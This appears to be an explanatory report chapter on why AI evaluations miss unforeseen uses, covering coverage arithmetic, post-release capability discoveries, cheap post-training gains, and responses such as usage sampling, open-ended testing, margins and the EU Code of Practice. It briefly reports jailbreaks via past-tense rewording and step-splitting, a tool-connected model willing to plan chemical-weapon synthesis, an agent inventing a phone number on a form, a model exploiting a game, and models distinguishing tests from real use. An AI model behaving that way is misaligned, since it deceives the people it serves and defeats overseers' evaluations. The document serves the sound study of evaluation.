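A larger and more varied benchmark would still miss some unforeseen uses. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite benchmark can measure general ability. Their title compares such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. Grover walks through rooms of carrots and of things found on walls, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

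Raji and colleagues describe how researchers choose the contents of real benchmarks. GLUE, a test of "general" language understanding, started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, and its developers discarded some for practical reasons such as licensing. ImageNet, a picture-recognition benchmark, took 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A high score on either shows that a model does well on that collection, a much narrower claim than the names suggest.

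This is a strong objection to calling any benchmark a measure of general ability, but a weaker one to using varied benchmarks for prediction, since Zhou and colleagues' ratings did predict results on held-out text benchmarks. A list of tasks also leaves out the conditions of use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a safeguard can turn out to be weaker than expected, even if the model has not improved, because nobody tested the safeguard with the tools and permissions users later gave the model.

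### What a gap in coverage can hide

Simple arithmetic shows how much an incomplete list can matter:

**overall success = (share of use tested × success there) + (share untested × success there)**

Suppose an evaluator's tests cover 70% of what people do with a model, and the model succeeds 90% of the time on those uses. The tested uses then contribute 63 percentage points (0.7 × 0.9) to its overall success rate, and the untested 30% could add anything from 0 to 30 points.

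| Success on the untested 30% | Overall success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 93% |

Adding more questions of the same kinds hardly narrows the range of possible overall success. With 400 test questions, the 90% figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With 40,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.15 points, but overall success could still be anywhere between 63% and 93%. Extending the tests to cover 85% of use would halve the width of that range. If the model still succeeded on 90% of the tested part, overall success would be between 76.5% and 91.5%.

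The range is this wide because the calculation assumes nothing about the untested uses. An evaluator can narrow the range with good evidence that the untested uses resemble the tested ones. However, the untested uses are probably not a random selection. People tend to write tests for tasks that are easy to describe and grade, so the untested uses are likely to be messier.

Evaluators also can't judge danger from overall success. If one use in 100,000 is an attempt to cause serious harm, leaving these attempts out of the tests changes overall success by at most 0.001 percentage points. But a service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive 1,000 of them daily. Evaluators have to search for dangerous uses deliberately, because tests that match ordinary use will almost never include them.

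### Abilities that came to light after release

Several abilities of language models became known only after people started using them. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of asking a model to reason step by step, which greatly improved results on some problems without any change to the model. They also cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do.

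Language models can also infer personal facts about people from what they write online. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues tested this by giving models collections of people's posts. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, the test used 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Models could still infer many attributes, such as location, after an anonymisation tool had removed the obvious personal details.

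OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months earlier. A test for memorised personal data would have missed this ability, because the model only had to combine clues in the user's prompt. According to the survey, people can make the same inferences, so the new danger was mainly that a model could make them quickly and cheaply about thousands of strangers.

New tools can make a model's otherwise harmless knowledge dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe a research group that connected a language model to the internet, a programming environment and a remotely controlled laboratory. The group reported that the model was sometimes willing to plan and carry out workable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. A test of the model without these tools could not have measured this.

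Users discover failures too. Years after GPT-3's release, one user found that a meaningless string, "solidgoldmagikarp", made it malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that researchers got past models' safety training by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense. It also describes models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers fine-tuned them to sound warm. Yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

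These cases show that late discoveries happen but not how often. Nobody has a list of the abilities that developers did anticipate, and publishing a finding after a model's release doesn't prove that the developer was unaware of it beforehand. Most of the examples are also several years old. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so an evaluator today would find those particular improvements in the first test.

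### How much later improvements can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the size of such improvements. They reviewed techniques that people apply after a model's main training, including prompting, tools, programs that coordinate several copies of a model, and methods for choosing the best of many answers. They expressed each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

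**compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model without the technique ÷ training compute actually used**

If a model with a web browser does as well as a model that has no browser but was trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some had gains above 20. The table gives a few of the estimates.

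| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
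| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

The word "over" appears so often because Davidson and colleagues usually had only a lower limit. For example, a tool-using model with 6.7 billion weights beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, but they could not tell how large a model it could have beaten. They relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate.

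The low cost matters as much as the gain. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and some of the techniques needed less than 0.01%, which is under $5,000, plus staff time. Many more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one, so the developer has little control over who improves it or for what purpose.

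These figures are hard to use mainly because the same technique can be worth thousands of times more compute on one task and nothing on another, as the last row of the table shows. An evaluator therefore can't apply one correction to every score. Newer models may also gain less from the techniques of 2023, which they already incorporate, but they can still gain from newer ones. Two settings that OpenAI already offered its customers nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

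### Five ways to respond

Evaluators can't test uses that nobody has thought of, but they can make such uses less common or leave room for them.

| Response | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling tasks from usage records | Common uses that evaluators overlooked | Rare, hidden and future uses |
| Open-ended exploration | Surprising successes and failures | Whatever the explorers don't try |
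| Testing with documents, tools and fine-tuning | Abilities that a determined user could bring out now | Gains from techniques that people invent later |
| Safety margins | Nothing specific, but they leave room for error | Gains larger than the margin |
| Retesting after release | Effects of new tools, techniques and habits | Harm that occurs before the next test |

### Sampling from real use

A developer can take a random sample of conversations, remove personal details, sort the conversations into kinds and write tests for each kind. The sample also gives an estimate of what it has missed. The method, known as Good–Turing estimation, comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

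**chance that the next use is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of uses sampled**

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 uses, and 600 of them are of a kind that appears only once. The chance that the next use will be of a new kind is then about 600 ÷ 10,000, or 6%. This is because a use set aside at random from the sample would look new compared with the rest only if no other use shared its kind, which is true of 600 of the 10,000.

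If the developer then wrote tests for every kind of use in the sample, the tests would cover about 94% of use. With 90% success on the tested part, overall success would lie between 84.6% and 90.6%, a much narrower range than before. That would be a lot of work, since at least 600 sets of tests would cover kinds of use that came up only once.

The estimate assumes that future use resembles past use. If the developer adds a tool that lets the model control a web browser, and a fifth of all use shifts to tasks that were impossible before, the chance that a given use is of a new kind rises to about 25% (20% from the new tasks, plus 6% of the remaining 80%). Evaluators could not have predicted this from the old sample. Usage records from an older model have a similar bias. Users soon stop asking for things that a model can't do, so its records contain few of the tasks that would show its successor's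 new abilities.

The estimate also depends on how narrowly evaluators define a kind of use. With 20 broad kinds, such as "writing" and "coding", every kind would appear many times and the estimate would be zero. If each conversation counted as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. The most useful definitions are narrow enough that success on one task is good evidence of success on others of the same kind.

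Sampling takes little work for a developer that already stores conversations, because a model can do most of the sorting. The larger drawbacks are the loss of privacy for users and the difficulty of outside scrutiny, since independent evaluators rarely have access to the records. Developers of open models have no records for copies that people run on their own machines. The statistical case for sampling is strong for ordinary use but weak for misuse, because malicious users have reason to hide what they are doing. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users can sometimes get harmful help by splitting a request into small steps, and each step might look like a common, harmless use.

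### Exploring without a fixed list

In open-ended testing, people or models try out a system and follow up on whatever looks interesting. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend a version in which an AI agent attempts a long, realistic task and researchers study the record of what it did in detail. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human.

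In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where some login details were. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which nobody had asked it to do. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for writing the app and almost all the rest was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. They told Apple four weeks before they announced the result, because the same method might soon let people flood the store with automated submissions.

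A conventional coding benchmark would have covered the $25 part but missed the invented phone number and the agent's ability to get through the forms and the review. Still, one success doesn't show how reliable the agent is, and one failure shows even less. If an agent can do something 20% of the time, a single attempt will miss that ability 80% of the time. Ten attempts would show it at least once 89% of the time, but at $1,000 each they would cost $10,000. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single experiment in which it had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

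Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Groups can't easily reproduce each other's results, and human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did alone. The records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may overlook something important. Researchers also still have to choose the task, so an app-store experiment can reveal unexpected behaviour in publishing an app but won't reveal an unexpected ability in chemistry.

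Exploration would cost much less and cover more if models chose the tasks, but the evidence that they can do this well is mixed. Models can be very good at finding unplanned strategies when a program keeps score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, exploited a card in Epoch AI's board game. Models seem worse at deciding what is worth testing, judging by the evaluations they designed for METR. For now, a sensible arrangement is for models to try many variations and for people to choose the areas and judge the results.

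### Testing with generous help

Evaluators can also give the model the help a determined user would have, including manuals, solved examples, software tools, plenty of computing time and fine-tuning on relevant data. This is the most direct way to account for learning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for instance, showed little knowledge of dangerous biology until the relevant text was in the prompt.

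Testing every combination would be expensive, since four choices of document, four sets of tools and three fine-tuning datasets already make 48 versions of the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could be dangerous can start by combining the most helpful options. If the model fails with all of that help, it will probably fail with less, and the evaluator can skip most of the other versions. But extra material can also lower a model's score, as a list of requirements from the wrong task did for GPT-5.1 on CL-bench, so the evaluator should also run a few simpler versions.

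Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, which a frontier developer can afford. Paying experts to choose the documents and prepare the data probably costs more than the fine-tuning itself. This approach has better evidence than the others, because learning gains and compute-equivalent gains both show how far a score without help can fall short. Its weakness is that evaluators can supply only the help they know about, so a test in early 2022 could not have included a prompting technique published later.

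A test that gives the model a lot of help can also exaggerate the danger. If a model succeeds only with a perfect manual, a specialist's dataset and $50,000 of computing time, few people could repeat the result. The evaluator should publish the score for each level of help, so that readers can compare that help with what a student, a criminal group or a government could provide.

### Leaving a margin

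Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which a developer applies safeguards before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous in some area once their training takes 10²⁷ operations, and later techniques typically improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The developer should then apply safeguards from 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the techniques could match a twentyfold increase, the safeguards should start at 5 × 10²⁵.

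Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. A developer could estimate it by comparing each earlier model's score before release with the best score anyone later achieved with that model. If three models had scored 30%, 40% and 35% on a test of a dangerous skill, and users later reached 42%, 48% and 52% with them, the gains would be 12, 8 and 17 percentage points. A margin of 10 points would have been too small in two of the three cases. Three models are too few to rule out a larger gain next time, but using their results is better than guessing.

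Margins are easy to administer, but they lead developers to add safeguards to models that would have been safe without them. Users may lose access to useful biology or security work for months. This loss is easier to justify when a mistake would be permanent, as with published weights, than when the developer can add safeguards to an online service within hours.

### Testing again after release

A developer can discover more by releasing a model in stages. Suppose one user in 10,000 would find some hidden ability by chance. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, a trial with 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a trial with 100,000 is almost certain to reveal it. These figures support Amodei's remark about a million users, but somebody also has to recognise the discovery and report it, and a user who profits from a dangerous ability has good reason not to report it.

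Retesting then measures how much has changed. The evaluator should repeat the original test as well as adding new ones, because a higher score on a new test alone could reflect either a better technique or an easier test. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if evaluators repeat a test on the open internet a year later, the agent may find a description of the solution online, so its success may not show that its ability has improved.

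Full evaluations are slow, so developers can run quick tests regularly and a full evaluation only after a large change, such as a new tool. Many abilities have been found after release, which is good evidence that later tests will find more. But a retest reduces harm only if the developer can still respond to the results, which is possible when the model is hosted online but not when its weights have been published.

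### The case for narrow tests

Raji and colleagues instead recommend testing concrete tasks in a specific setting and making no claim beyond them. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters doesn't need to know whether the model can write legal contracts. It can cover nearly all of its intended use by collecting real letters and having doctors grade the summaries.

A narrow test also lets evaluators set a pass mark that suits the consequences of a mistake. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises, but someone who plans to eat wild mushrooms needs 99% or more. An average over both tasks would not show whether a model met either standard.

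A developer can close the coverage gap without new tests by restricting use. In the earlier illustration, tests covered 70 of every 100 uses. If the developer blocked 25 of the 30 untested uses, the tests would cover 70 of the remaining 75, or 93%. Overall success would lie between 84% and about 91%, compared with 63% to 93% before, but users would lose a quarter of what they were doing with the model.

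For a company or hospital with one well-defined purpose, this is probably the best approach, though there can still be surprises. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a collection of more than 300,000 real interactions. The approach is much less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't list the purposes of millions of customers and would lose most of the product's value by restricting it to a few. Narrow tests also can't protect the public from someone who ignores the restrictions.

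### What official documents say

The *International AI Safety Report* treats the evaluation gap as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risks and gives three reasons for it. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, good benchmark performance doesn't reliably predict behaviour in practice, and evaluators testing a model before release can't foresee every way it may fail. The report adds that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts evaluators choose, which makes it hard to prove that a model can't do something dangerous. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so even a well-chosen test may not show how a model will behave later. The report summarises evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

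The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns several of the responses above into commitments. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

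Signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". An appendix on elicitation, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires evaluators to match both the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects others to use it. The suggested methods include tools, fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time.

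The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, evaluations that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Developers must also describe their assumptions about how people will use the model and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

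After release, signatories have to keep gathering information about what their models can do. The code's examples include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and monitoring public forums for new patterns of use. Signatories must generally also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which would let them look for abilities that the safeguards hide.

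Developers must update their safety report when a model's abilities or uses change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. That interval is long by current standards, since only two months separated Claude Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.2. Developers who deliberately change a model must assess it again before putting it on the market, but users can discover a new technique before any assessment has covered it.

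The code leaves the most difficult quantities open, calling for an "appropriate" margin without giving a size and for open-ended testing without specifying how much. Fixed numbers would soon have become outdated, but without them a developer could meet the wording with little effort, so much depends on how regulators interpret it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, so regulators could ask a developer how it chose its margin and repeat the tests themselves.
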